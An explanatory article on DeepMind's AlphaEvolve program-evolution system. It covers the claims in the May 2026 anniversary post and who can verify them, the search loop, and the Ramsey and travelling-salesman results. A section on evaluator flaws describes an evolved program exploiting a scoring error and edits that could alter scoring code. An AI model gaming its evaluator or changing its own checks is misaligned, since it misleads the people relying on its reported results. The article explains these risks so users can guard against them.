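# AlphaEvolve's first year: what Google DeepMind reported in May 2026 and the evidence behind it

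## AlphaEvolve and the May 2026 report

AlphaEvolve is a system that improves computer programs. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, announced it in May 2025. A user gives AlphaEvolve a working program and a test that scores it. Google's Gemini models then repeatedly rewrite the program, building on the versions that score best. Google's engineers have used the system on databases and chips, mathematicians on open problems, and companies on tasks such as planning warehouse workers' routes.

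Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a blog post of a few pages published on 7 May 2026, is the company's own summary of the system's first year. Its claims range from DNA sequencing and power grids to advertising. Anyone can verify some of them by using a computer to check a mathematical object, but others rest on measurements that only Google or one of its customers could make.

### The basic terms

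AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, Google's family of large language models (AI models trained on text and code), to propose changes to a program. The search begins with a seed program, which *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) defines as code that is ready to compile and already solves the problem, though perhaps badly. According to the system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the seed can consist of one-line functions that only return a constant. Each rewritten version of the program is a candidate program, whether or not it has been scored.

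The scores come from the evaluator, which is code that the user writes. It runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, which AlphaEvolve tries to increase. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a search for the largest graph (a network of points and connecting lines) with some property. The evaluator runs the candidate program to produce a graph, checks that the graph has the property, and returns its size as the score. Computer scientists call the whole procedure evolutionary search. It repeatedly selects good candidates and varies them to make new ones.

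The need for an evaluator also limits which tasks the system can handle. Novikov and colleagues say tasks that require manual experiments are outside its scope. A sequencing model, a power grid and a warehouse round have little in common except that a computer can grade attempts at them, which partly explains why the same blog post covers all three.

The last basic term is the baseline, the earlier method or program that a result is compared with. A 10% gain over a weak baseline may be worth less than a 1% gain over a good one. Sometimes the seed program is also the baseline. FM Logistic, a logistics company, started from the algorithm it already used to plan warehouse rounds in Poland, and *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) measures the gain against that algorithm. In other cases the two are unrelated. For matrix multiplication,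 Novikov and colleagues seeded the search with a standard numerical optimization routine, but the baseline was the existing record, set by a method that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969.

### From FunSearch to general availability

Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) presented a forerunner of AlphaEvolve in *FunSearch* on 14 December 2023. FunSearch already had a seed program, a pool of programs, a language model to write new ones and an automatic evaluator. It evolved a single function, typically of no more than 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can work on whole files and hundreds of lines.

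Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025. The white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), is dated 16 May, and Novikov and colleagues posted it to a public preprint server on 16 June. At that point the system was an internal tool, with an access programme planned for selected academics. Google Cloud, which rents out computing, opened a private preview for businesses on 9 December 2025.

Research papers came out in the meantime:

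- In September 2025, *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) used graphs found by AlphaEvolve to prove results in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers.
- In October 2025, *Quantum computation of molecular geometry via many-body nuclear spin echoes* (2025) described an experiment on Willow, Google's quantum processor.
- In November 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) covered a broad set of mathematical problems.
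- In March 2026, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, improved nine bounds on Ramsey numbers, a classic subject in the mathematics of graphs.

By 7 May 2026, much of what the anniversary post describes was already public in more detail. On 9 July, Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) sets out the terms of use and adds statements from customers. *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) is a short notice that confirms the launch.

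### What the post claims

The AlphaEvolve team signed the May 2026 post collectively and arranged it by use: social impact and sustainability, research, Google's AI infrastructure, and commercial applications. Most results get a sentence or two. The post gives about a dozen headline figures, with almost no description of the data or test procedures, and only occasionally specifies the baseline. It quotes four people: the mathematician Terence Tao, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, and one employee each of PacBio, which makes DNA sequencing machines, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software.

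Readers have to look outside the post for the evidence, and the amount available varies widely. The post gives Ramsey numbers only two words, but a full paper covers them. It also mentions "cryptography for user privacy" without detail, but *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) covers work of this kind. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting them, and the paper deals with running it on Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). PacBio published its own account, *Improving HiFi sequencing accuracy with Google DeepConsensus and AlphaEvolve* (2026), a week before the post. Sanu and Nawalgaria (2026) gave a longer account of Schrödinger's result in *How Schrödinger sped up molecular discovery by 4x with Alphaevolve*, published on 30 June, nearly eight weeks after the post.

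The table below keeps the post's own measures. A dash means that the post gives no figure.

| Field | Claim in the May 2026 post | Who measured it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 30% fewer variant detection errors | Google; PacBio measured read accuracy on its machines | Instrument data |
| Power grids | Neural network's ability to find feasible solutions up from 14% to over 88% | Google | Test set |
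| Natural disasters | Accuracy of risk prediction up 5%, over 20 categories | Google | Test set |
| Quantum computing | Circuits with 10 times lower error than conventionally optimized ones | Google | Hardware experiment |
| Erdős problems | Helped solve some of them (—) | Mathematicians; open to checking by anyone | Witness or proof |
| Ramsey numbers | Better lower bounds (—) | Nagda and colleagues; open to checking by anyone | Witness |
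| Traveling Salesman Problem | Better lower bounds (—) | *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*; open to checking by anyone | Witness and proof |
| Microeconomics | New market limits (—) | Researchers; open to checking by anyone | Proof |
| Cryptography | Rapid advance (—) | Research team | Published comparison |
| Neuroscience, neural networks, synthetic data, AI safety | New models, components and safeguards (—) | Research teams | Published comparison |
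| TPU design | Circuit built into next-generation chips (—) | Google | Production use, without a measurement |
| Cache replacement | Two days of work in place of months | Google | Google's account of working time |
| Spanner, Google's database | 20% less write amplification | Google | Production measurement |
| Compilers | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage | Google | Production measurement |
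| Klarna (payments) | Training speed of a large model doubled | Klarna | Customer report |
| Substrate (chipmaking) | "Multi-fold" increase in simulation speed | Substrate | Customer report |
| FM Logistic (warehouses) | 10.4% better routing, over 15,000 km a year saved | FM Logistic | Customer report |
| WPP (advertising) | 10% accuracy gain over manual optimization | WPP | Customer report |
| Schrödinger (chemistry) | About 4 times faster training and use of molecular models | Schrödinger | Customer report |

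The figures in these rows measure different things, so they can't be ranked by size. The 30% for DNA sequencing is a reduction in errors, the 88% for power grids is a success rate, and the tenfold gain in quantum computing is a ratio of two error levels. The 5% for natural disasters could be a gain of five percentage points or a 5% gain relative to the earlier accuracy, and it is unclear from the post which is meant.

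Some of the post's wording also needs careful reading. It reports better "lower bounds for the Traveling Salesman Problem", which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* identifies as a result about hardness of approximation, meaning a limit on how close any fast algorithm can be sure of coming to the shortest route. The result is not about finding shorter routes, unlike FM Logistic's, which the post also connects with the Traveling Salesman Problem. On power grids, Kohli and Vahdat are more guarded than the post. In Google's companion note, *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*, they describe potential that the system showed "in simulations".

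### Who can check what

The last column of the table matters because a reader's reasons for believing a claim depend on who could catch a mistake in it.

A witness is a mathematical object whose existence proves a claim. One of the bounds from Nagda and colleagues is that the Ramsey number R(3,13) is at least 61. This number is the smallest number of points at which every graph must contain either 3 points all joined to one another or 13 points with no line between any two of them. A single graph with 60 points that contains neither proves the bound. Anyone can check such a graph with a standard program in minutes, without knowing how AlphaEvolve found it or having to trust Google. If a result also needs an argument in prose, an expert has to read it. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* makes the same distinction between correctness that a computer can confirm alone and correctness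 that a specialist certifies.

The molecular simulations on the Willow quantum processor are harder to repeat because few laboratories have a processor of similar quality. The simulations used nine and fifteen of Willow's 105 qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits). A physicist can still use the components' published error rates to judge whether the results are plausible.

The PacBio result is easier to check, because the improved software is going out to laboratories that own PacBio's machines. They can sequence DNA whose make-up they already know and count the errors. A laboratory would have to run its own test to confirm the 30% in the post, because PacBio's published figure is for the share of highly accurate reads, which is a different quantity.

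AlphaEvolve may try thousands of candidate programs against the same test set, so the winner's score can partly reflect peculiarities of that data. Researchers can check for this by testing the winner on held-out data, which play no part in the search. The held-out score is good evidence of how the program will perform on similar data. Whether that performance carries over to a real power grid under strain depends on how closely the test cases resemble those conditions. Published comparisons raise the same question, and their results also depend on the choice of baseline, but other researchers can at least examine and challenge a published method and baseline.

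Outsiders cannot check production measurements. Write amplification, the figure for Spanner, is the amount of data a database writes to storage divided by the amount its users asked it to write. It depends on what those users store and how Google runs its machines, and nobody outside the company can see either. Google has good instruments and, because it pays for the storage, a strong reason to get the number right for its own purposes. But readers of the post cannot tell over what period Google measured, on which part of the workload, or what else changed at the time.

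Customer reports are partly independent of Google. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius explain that in the Google Cloud service, the evaluator runs on the customer's side and AlphaEvolve receives only the scores. The customer therefore decides what counts as an improvement. However, Google publishes most of the accounts, and its employees often write or co-write them. FM Logistic also gives the 10.4% figure on its own website, where it describes a reduction in picking distance. The May post reports a 10% gain for WPP, but in July WPP's lead data scientist put it at 5–10% across different uses.

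Results without a witness can be more valuable than results with one. If the measurement is right, a database that writes a fifth less to storage saves money every day, whereas a new Ramsey bound is certain but has no obvious use.

### Older results that press summaries mixed in

Google DeepMind's announcement of 14 May 2025 reported two of AlphaEvolve's best-known achievements, which the May 2026 post does not mention. One is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method needs 49. The other is a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

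Press summaries have mixed AlphaEvolve's May 2025 results with later ones. AlgeriaTech put the 0.7% figure in the same sentence as the gains at Klarna and FM Logistic, then turned to the "May 2026 impact report". Tech Jacks Solutions listed the 48 multiplications as the benchmark in an entry on the system's first year of deployment. The dates are easy to confuse because Google's product pages repeat the older figures. In December 2025, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria repeated the 0.7% and two other figures from the original announcement, a 23% speedup of one component of Gemini's training and a resulting 1% cut in total training time. A speedup of up to 32.5% for FlashAttention, a widely used routine in language models, also dates from May 2025.

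In 2025, Google DeepMind described a rewrite that removed unnecessary bits from a TPU arithmetic circuit for an "upcoming" chip. In 2026, Dean described a counterintuitive TPU circuit design that went into the silicon of "next-generation" chips. The 2026 post does not connect the two, so it is unclear whether they are the same result.

The mistake over dates matters most for the 0.7% figure, because it makes an early success look like a product of the past year. Novikov and colleagues attribute the scheduling rule to an early version of AlphaEvolve. The rule had been in production for over a year by May 2025, so it was more than two years old when the anniversary post came out.

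## How the system searches for better programs

All of these results came from the same loop, which Google DeepMind sets out in six lines of code in its white paper. On each pass, AlphaEvolve picks a program to improve, along with a few others for inspiration, and builds a prompt from them. A language model writes an edit. AlphaEvolve then applies the edit, runs the evaluator on the new program and stores the program with its scores.

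### One cycle, step by step

The user first puts special comment lines before and after the code that AlphaEvolve may change. The search starts from this marked code. The rest of the file stays fixed, connecting the marked parts and letting the evaluator call them. In a tutorial on packing 26 circles into a square, for example, Google marks the functions that choose the circles' positions and sizes and leaves the overlap checks unmarked.

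Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends a seed that is reasonable but not highly optimized, because a nearly optimal program leaves the search little room to improve. When the seed is also the baseline, part of the gain may come from starting with a program that wasn't highly optimized.

AlphaEvolve then builds the prompt from the current program, several earlier ones with their scores, and instructions for proposing a change. The user can add background knowledge, such as equations, pieces of code or whole research papers. AlphaEvolve can also vary the wording at random, or have a language model write extra instructions. AlphaEvolve stores these instructions in a separate database and evolves them alongside the programs.

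The white paper illustrates this step with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt shows an earlier version with 79.6% accuracy and the current one with 86.2%. The model's answer first explains briefly that the current network is small. It then increases the number of building blocks from three to six and switches to a training method that is better at keeping the network from learning its training examples too closely, a problem called overfitting.

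The model usually writes an edit in pairs, each giving the exact lines to find and the lines that replace them. This keeps changes small in a large file. For short programs, the user can have the model rewrite the whole block.

In 2025, Google DeepMind used the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce most of the ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to contribute occasional better ones. Cloud customers can choose one or two models and set the share of calls that goes to each. In its tutorial, Google sends 70% of calls to a Flash model and 30% to a Pro model. Customers who don't choose get a single default model, which Google Cloud has changed three times since June 2026, most recently to Gemini 4 Argon on 26 October. The same seed and evaluator can therefore give different results in different months. The results in the May 2026 post predate all three changes.

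Next, the evaluator runs the new program. In the circle-packing tutorial, the score is the sum of the circles' radii. If circles overlap or stick out of the square, the evaluator returns a score of minus infinity and a note on what went wrong. Later prompts can include this note.

AlphaEvolve starts new cycles before earlier ones finish, so many edits and tests run at the same time. Its designers wanted to try as many ideas as possible within a given computing budget, even if some individual steps take longer.

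FunSearch, the forerunner from 2023, ran a similar loop with much less information in each prompt. According to Google DeepMind, it used millions of samples from small language models and gained nothing from larger ones. Each evaluation could take no more than 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve typically needs only thousands of samples, so it can use around 100 hours of computing time to evaluate each candidate. This lets it work on problems where every test is slow, such as training a machine learning model. FunSearch also supported only Python and a single score, whereas AlphaEvolve works with any programming language and can handle several scores.

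### How the database keeps variety

AlphaEvolve's database has to keep some programs that are not among the best overall. If it kept only the highest-scoring ones, it would soon fill up with near-copies of one program, and every prompt would contain the same idea. A different approach that started out worse might never get the few further edits it needed to improve.

The white paper briefly describes a search algorithm inspired by two older techniques, MAP-Elites and island models, but does not give its settings. Papers on similar systems supply more detail.

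Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced MAP-Elites in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user chooses a few features to classify programs by. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* mentions length and code complexity as examples. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid, and each cell holds the best program of its type. A new program competes only with the one already in its cell. For example, a 20-line program with a score of 80 keeps its place even if a 200-line program scores 95.

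Islands are separate subpopulations of programs. Each evolves on its own for a while, so an early success on one island can't crowd out the programs on the others. From time to time, copies of the best programs move to other islands.

*Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026), for example, adapts AlphaEvolve's method to find programs that shorten prompts for language models. The researchers set up six islands in a ring, each with a grid of 48 cells, which gave room for 288 programs in total. They sorted programs into the cells by the complexity of their code and by how much they shortened the text. At fixed intervals, each island passed copies of its best programs to its two neighbours.

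Other systems use different grids. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes an OpenEvolve search that sorted programs by length and by how different their code was. OpenEvolve is an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), each feature has ten ranges, and the language model receives its island's grid and the scores of its latest program. These settings illustrate how the techniques work, but AlphaEvolve's own may differ. Testing whether the techniques contribute much to the results requires experiments that remove them one at a time.

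### Cheap tests first

A full test can take hours, and most candidates aren't good enough to justify one. AlphaEvolve therefore lets the user arrange tests in order of difficulty, and only candidates that do well enough on the early tests go on to the later ones. A small first run catches programs that don't work. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, which concerns the rules for discarding data from a language model's working memory, this screening reduced computation by a factor of about eight compared with testing every candidate in full. The drawback is that the search loses any program that does badly on the small tests but would have done well on the full one.

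Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends that cloud customers use three stages of evaluation. The first checks whether the code runs and is safe to run, the second whether its answers are correct, and the third how well it performs. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* suggests allowing about ten minutes per evaluation and reserving resource-intensive tests for promising candidates.

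The two documents give different advice on programs that are partly correct. *Quantify the optimization target* recommends a hard gate, so that a wrong program gets a failure score however fast it is. *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit. A program that passes four tests out of five would get 0.8, so the search can rank it above a program that passes none. Partial credit is useful early on, when few candidates are correct. But unless the penalty for failed tests is large, a fast but incorrect program can outrank a slower correct one, so the user still has to require the final program to pass every test.

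### Handling several scores

Users often want more than one thing from a program, such as high accuracy and a short running time. The simplest way to combine these goals is to add their scores with weights. Because AlphaEvolve always maximizes, the user negates quantities that should be small, such as running time. The user also has to bring the scores to similar scales first, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate the total.

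Badly chosen weights can make the search optimise for the wrong goal. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* gives the example of a program that plays in a tournament. Many candidates will win the same number of matches, so it helps to add a small bonus for points scored within matches. The total bonus must be worth less than one win, or the search may favour programs that score more points but win fewer matches.

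The alternative is to keep the scores separate. Suppose one program is 95% accurate and takes 120 milliseconds, and another is 90% accurate and takes 40. Neither beats the other on both scores. The programs that no other program beats on every score form the Pareto frontier. The cloud version of the database tracks this frontier and the best program on each individual score, and it can pick programs from either group to edit further. Google Cloud recommends three to five scores at most, because with many more, almost every program is on the frontier and the search has little basis for choosing between them.

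Google DeepMind found that scoring programs on several measures often improved the result on the main one, even when the user cared about only that measure. This may be because programs that do well on different measures tend to work in different ways, so including them in the prompts adds more varied ideas.

The white paper describes using a language model to grade qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as simplicity. Google Cloud advises against using such grades directly as the score in its newer documentation, because they are slow to produce, inconsistent and easy to exploit. It suggests instead showing pairs of outputs to an expert, recording which one the expert prefers, and fitting a fixed formula to those choices.

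### Solutions, builders and search algorithms

A company that uses the search to improve a database or a warehouse runs the winning program itself. Mathematicians usually want an object, such as a graph or an arrangement of points, and need the program only to produce it. They can set up the search in three main ways.

The most direct way to search for a mathematical object is to evolve the object itself, written as a list of numbers or symbols. A second way is to evolve a program that builds the object from a rule, as FunSearch did. Many interesting objects are highly symmetric and can be described in short programs, even when they would be hard to find by making small changes to a long list of numbers.

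The third way is to evolve a search algorithm. Each candidate program gets a fixed amount of time, for example 100 seconds, to look for the best object it can, and its score is the quality of that object. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* calls this "search mode" and explains that calling a language model is slow and expensive compared with testing an object such as a graph. In search mode, a single call produces a program that can test millions of objects.

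Candidate programs in search mode normally start from the best object found so far. Early successful programs tend to make large changes, and later ones make fine adjustments. Several programs may therefore have built the final object in sequence, and the last might be unable to produce it from scratch. This makes the search harder to interpret, but anyone can still check the object.

Google DeepMind suspects that builders are better for symmetric objects and search algorithms for irregular ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* also describes experiments with programs that have to work for any size of problem. One test was the Thomson problem, which is to find the lowest-energy arrangement of electrons on a sphere. The evaluator averaged the results for 21 numbers of electrons, from 4 to 500. Most of the resulting programs combined a simple starting arrangement with a few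 steps of numerical adjustment. They ran reasonably fast, but it was hard to prove anything about how they would behave for larger numbers of electrons.

### A worked example with four points

The Tammes problem asks how to place n points on a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. For four points, the mathematician László Fejes Tóth showed that the best positions are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where every pair is about 109.5 degrees apart, measured from the centre of the sphere.

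Suppose that the evaluator runs a candidate program, takes the four positions it returns and uses the smallest angle between any two of them as the score. The programs below and their intermediate scores are invented for illustration and do not come from an AlphaEvolve run. The seed puts all four points on the equator, giving each as a longitude and a latitude in degrees:

```python
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
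def place_points():
    return [(0, 0), (90, 0), (180, 0), (270, 0)]
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

| Program | What it does | Score (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Spaces four points evenly around the equator | 90° |
| First rewrite | Puts one point at the north pole and spaces three evenly around the circle at 10° south | 100° |
| Second rewrite | Keeps this layout, tries every whole degree from 0° to 40° south for the three lower points, and returns the best result | 109° |

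The first rewrite can be improved because the lower points are 100 degrees from the pole but about 117 degrees from one another. Moving them further south evens out the distances. The second rewrite finds the best whole-degree position, 19° south. Another edit that tried smaller steps would raise the score to 109.5 degrees, the highest any correct program can reach.

The seed and the first rewrite write out a solution, whereas the second rewrite is a small search algorithm. All three work for only this number of points. A program for the general problem would have to take the number of points, n, as an input and compute the positions from it. A database that sorts programs by length might keep the first rewrite alongside the second because it is the best very short program.

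*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a search-mode run on the Tammes problem that scored the smallest straight-line distance between points instead of the smallest angle. After roughly ten hours, AlphaEvolve matched the best known values for 3, 7 and 12 points to eight decimal places. For 200 points on a sphere of radius 1, it reached a smallest distance of 0.26082, slightly below the best known value of 0.26099. The evolved programs often handled some small numbers of points case by case, then ran a general optimization routine.

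### When the evaluator leaves something out

The search improves whatever the evaluator measures. If the user leaves a requirement out of the evaluator, nothing else in the loop enforces it. In the four-point example, an evaluator that didn't count the points would give a score of 120 degrees to a program that returned only three points, evenly spaced around the equator. If the score were straight-line distance and the evaluator didn't check that the points lay on the sphere, a program could raise its score without limit by moving them outwards.

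*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* documents a real case. The problem is to find the smallest share of all possible triangles (three points all joined to one another) that a very large graph can have, given its share of all possible lines. The answer, plotted against the share of lines, is a curve with a series of arches that bulge upwards. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already proved its exact shape.

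AlphaEvolve had to write a program that returned 100 graphs, without being told what the problem was. Each graph gave one point on the plot, either on the curve or above it. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area scored better. Using straight lines was a flaw, because a line between two points on one of the curve's arches runs below the arch, through combinations of lines and triangles that no graph can have. The evolved program chose points whose connecting lines cut off as much of the arches as possible, so the measured area was smaller than the area under the true curve, which is impossible for a correct solution.

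The repair relied on the fact that the curve never falls as the share of lines grows and never rises more than three times as fast as that share. From each point, the new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left and a line with a slope of three to the right, then measured the area under all of these lines. That area can't be smaller than the true area, whichever points the program chooses. With the new score, the search converged to the correct curve.

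The researchers spotted the error because they knew the best possible score. Nobody knows that score for an open problem, so such an error can look like a discovery until someone checks the object the program produced. Researchers can sometimes anticipate such errors. In a search for a convex polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance from it, they designed the score to penalize very short sides, because a program could otherwise have made the distances nearly equal by crowding corners together.

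Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists other ways in which a high score can mislead. A program may improve one part of a combined score but not the rest, or gain more by breaking a rule than it loses to the penalty. It may also benefit from rounding errors, or from test data that have leaked into the material it can use. Google Cloud's suggested precautions include running each program twice to see whether the answers agree, testing the winner on held-out data, and being suspicious of any program that finishes in microseconds, since it may contain a stored answer.

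Another precaution is to check that the code outside the markers hasn't changed. Google's tutorial treats that code as fixed, but it stays fixed only if the software that applies the edits enforces the markers. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* points out that OpenEvolve's software did not. Without that enforcement, an edit could change the scoring code as well as the program if both are in the same file.

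*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months uncovering constraints they had not thought to state.

### The cloud version

In the cloud service, customers run the evaluator and Google supplies everything else. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists Google's parts as the language models, the program database, the component that builds prompts and the software that connects them.

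A small control program on the customer's side requests a candidate program from Google. Google sends one with a code that reserves it, so that two machines don't score the same candidate. The customer's evaluator runs the candidate, and the control program returns the scores with the reservation code. It can also add short notes about errors or slow spots. Google stores the result and can then use the candidate for further edits.

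By default, a search stops after 100 candidates or 24 hours. Google Cloud allows a search to run for up to seven days and 100,000 candidates, with up to 30 in progress at once. If a program runs for more than 30 minutes, the customer's software should stop it and submit a large negative score, because the reservation otherwise blocks the candidate.

The evaluator can run almost anywhere. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* links to examples that run on an ordinary computer, a rented server and a cluster of graphics processors that trains a language model for each test. Customers can also use their own laboratory hardware or commercial chip simulators. Since the evaluator executes code that no person has read, Google Cloud tells customers to scan each candidate program for forbidden commands before running it.

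This arrangement lets customers keep their test data on their own machines. Google receives the program's code, the problem description, the scores and any notes. But if the evaluator has a flaw like the one in the triangle problem, the customer has to find it.

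## Mathematical results with proofs or checkable examples

For some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results, the object it found is the whole proof, but others also required people to prove a good deal more.

### Ramsey numbers

In any group of six people, there are three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. A group of five may have neither. Mathematicians write this as R(3,3) = 6. In general, R(r,s) is the smallest group size that guarantees r people who all know one another or s who are all strangers.

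A ring of five points, each joined to its two neighbours, proves the lower bound on R(3,3). No three points are all joined, and any three include a pair of neighbours, so no three are all unjoined either. R(3,3) is therefore at least 6. Proving that it is at most 6 means showing that every graph on six points contains three points that are all joined or all unjoined. AlphaEvolve searches for examples, so it can raise lower bounds but can't reduce upper ones.

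Apart from trivial cases, mathematicians know the exact value of R(r,s) for only nine pairs of r and s. The survey *Small Ramsey Numbers* (Radziszowski, 1994, last revised in April 2026) puts R(3,13) between 61 and 68 and R(4,15) between 159 and 364. An error in its 1995 version shows the value of checking. That version listed a lower bound of 60 for R(3,13), but the construction behind it was wrong, and a valid proof of 60 came only in 2015.

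Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve nine lower bounds. Most of the successful programs started from a circulant graph, in which the points lie on a circle and two points are joined if the distance between them is on a fixed list. The other two started from graphs based on squares or cubes in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after reaching a fixed value.

| Ramsey number | Earlier lower bound | Bound found with AlphaEvolve | Starting graph |
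|---|---|---|---|
| R(3,13) | 60 | 61 | Circulant |
| R(3,18) | 99 | 100 | Circulant |
| R(4,13) | 138 | 139 | Based on cubes |
| R(4,14) | 147 | 148 | Circulant |
| R(4,15) | 158 | 159 | Based on squares |
| R(4,16) | 170 | 174 | Circulant |
| R(4,18) | 205 | 209 | Circulant |
| R(4,19) | 213 | 219 | Circulant |
| R(4,20) | 234 | 237 | Circulant |

Radziszowski credits the first five in the April revision, which still gives the older values for the other four. AlphaEvolve also matched the best known bounds in many other cases, including all nine pairs with a known exact value.

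People designed the scoring rule used in the search. Each candidate program returns two graphs. The first must be valid, meaning that it contains neither forbidden pattern, or the program scores −1. A valid graph's score is its number of points, doubled if the graph is as large as the record and quadrupled if it is larger. For R(3,13), where the record graph had 59 points, a valid graph with 58 points would score 58, one with 59 would score 118, and one with 60 would score 240.

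The second graph can earn a small bonus if it is larger than the first and nearly valid. The rule counts its violations, which are the forbidden patterns it contains, and compares them with the number expected in a random graph of the same size:

bonus = ½ × (1 − violations ÷ expected violations), or zero if this is negative

In the case of R(3,3), for example, the ring of five points equals the record, so it scores 2 × 5 = 10. The second graph has six points in two groups of three, with every point joined to all the points in the other group. No three points are all joined, but each group is a set of three unjoined points, so there are two violations. A random graph on six points has 20 sets of three, and each has a one in four chance of being all joined or all unjoined, so the expected number of violations is 5. The bonus is ½ × (1 − 2/5) = 0.3, and the total score is 10.3.

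The bonus never exceeds one half, so it can't make up for losing even one point in the valid graph. It does separate programs stuck at the same size, so the search can favor whichever is closer to the next size up.

Most of the winning programs build a symmetric graph first, and some then add points one at a time and repair the violations. The program for R(3,13) connects each new point to the existing sets of 12 unjoined points, which would otherwise grow to the forbidden 13. It then adds or removes individual lines, giving more weight to whichever kind of violation is currently dominant. The program for R(4,19) sometimes replaces two distances in its list with their sum and difference. This step is labelled "Quantum Teleportation" in Gemini's summary of the code, but it has nothing to do with quantum physics.

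AlphaEvolve did not find a general method for Ramsey numbers. Nagda and colleagues report that a program that succeeded on one Ramsey number didn't seem to work on others, even when they let it run for a reasonably long time. For R(3,3) and R(3,4), the programs contained no search, because the language model had written out the known graphs from memory. The scoring rule and the outer search loop stayed the same, but AlphaEvolve had to evolve a new program for each case.

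In August 2026, *Ramsey number R(4,20) ≥ 252* (Yu, 2026) improved one of the nine bounds with a circulant graph on 251 points, 15 more than AlphaEvolve's. Yu chose the distances between joined points from families of numbers related to fifth powers modulo 251, by analogy with an earlier graph for R(4,22) that uses fourth powers. A desktop computer confirmed in under two seconds that the graph has no set of 20 points with no two joined. AlphaEvolve's winning program for R(4,20) had concentrated on graphs of 180 to 240 points, which are smaller than Yu's. Yu's graph also raises the bound for R(4,21), which had stood at 242 since 1999.

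The other eight bounds appear to stand. In *Ramsey Is Back*, Coniglio, Furini and colleagues (2026) improved 25 bounds of the form R(3,n) with integer programming, a conventional technique for optimizing over whole numbers. They cite AlphaEvolve's "only" nine improvements as a sign of the problem's difficulty. But their new bounds begin at n = 24, and Nagda and colleagues stopped at 22, so the two sets of bounds don't overlap.

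### Limits on approximation

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. In the metric version, going directly from one place to another is never longer than going through a third. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of places. Computer scientists know no fast algorithm that always finds the shortest trip, so they also look for fast algorithms that guarantee a trip at most a certain multiple of the shortest length. The best multiple so far is very slightly below 1.5.

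Hardness results limit how close to the shortest trip a fast algorithm can be guaranteed to get. Miroslav Chlebík and Janka Chlebíková had proved that guaranteeing any factor below 117/116 is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it could be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can do that. With AlphaEvolve's help, Nagda and colleagues raised the factor to 111/110. If the shortest trip is 11,000 kilometres long, no fast algorithm can guarantee a trip shorter than 11,100 kilometres, unless that belief is wrong. The earlier result put the limit at about 11,095 kilometres.

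The limit covers even fast algorithms that nobody has invented yet. The best possible guarantee could still be anywhere from about 0.9% to almost 50% above the shortest trip.

The proof starts from a list of equations, each stating whether the sum of three variables, all 0 or 1, is even or odd. It converts the list into a map on which the length of the shortest trip depends on how many of the equations can hold at once. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish lists in which nearly all the equations can hold at once from lists in which only about half can. An algorithm that always found a trip close enough to the shortest could tell these two kinds of list apart.

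A gadget is the small piece of the map that represents one equation. A trip can cover the gadget in a shorter distance if the equation holds than if it fails. For Chlebík and Chlebíková's gadget, that distance was 13 when the equation held and 14 when it failed. For the one AlphaEvolve found, it is 10 when the equation holds and at least 11 when it fails. The difference is still at least 1, but it is now a larger share of the total.

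The new gadget improves the factor from 117/116 to 111/110 by saving 3 per equation. The old factor corresponds to a total of 58 per equation when all the equations hold and 58.5 when half of them fail, because the penalty then averages ½ per equation. The saving lowers these totals to 55 and 55.5, and 55.5/55 equals 111/110.

People did all of the proof except the gadget, which AlphaEvolve found. Chlebík and Chlebíková had analysed all parts of their map together, so there was no separate part for AlphaEvolve to improve. Nagda and colleagues reorganized the argument so that the final factor depended on two properties of the gadget that a computer can calculate. They say this took more human work than any other result in the paper. They also concede that conventional software might have found the simpler of their two travelling-salesman gadgets if given the number of points to use. They consider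 the other gadget's tens of millions of conditions too many for such software to check.

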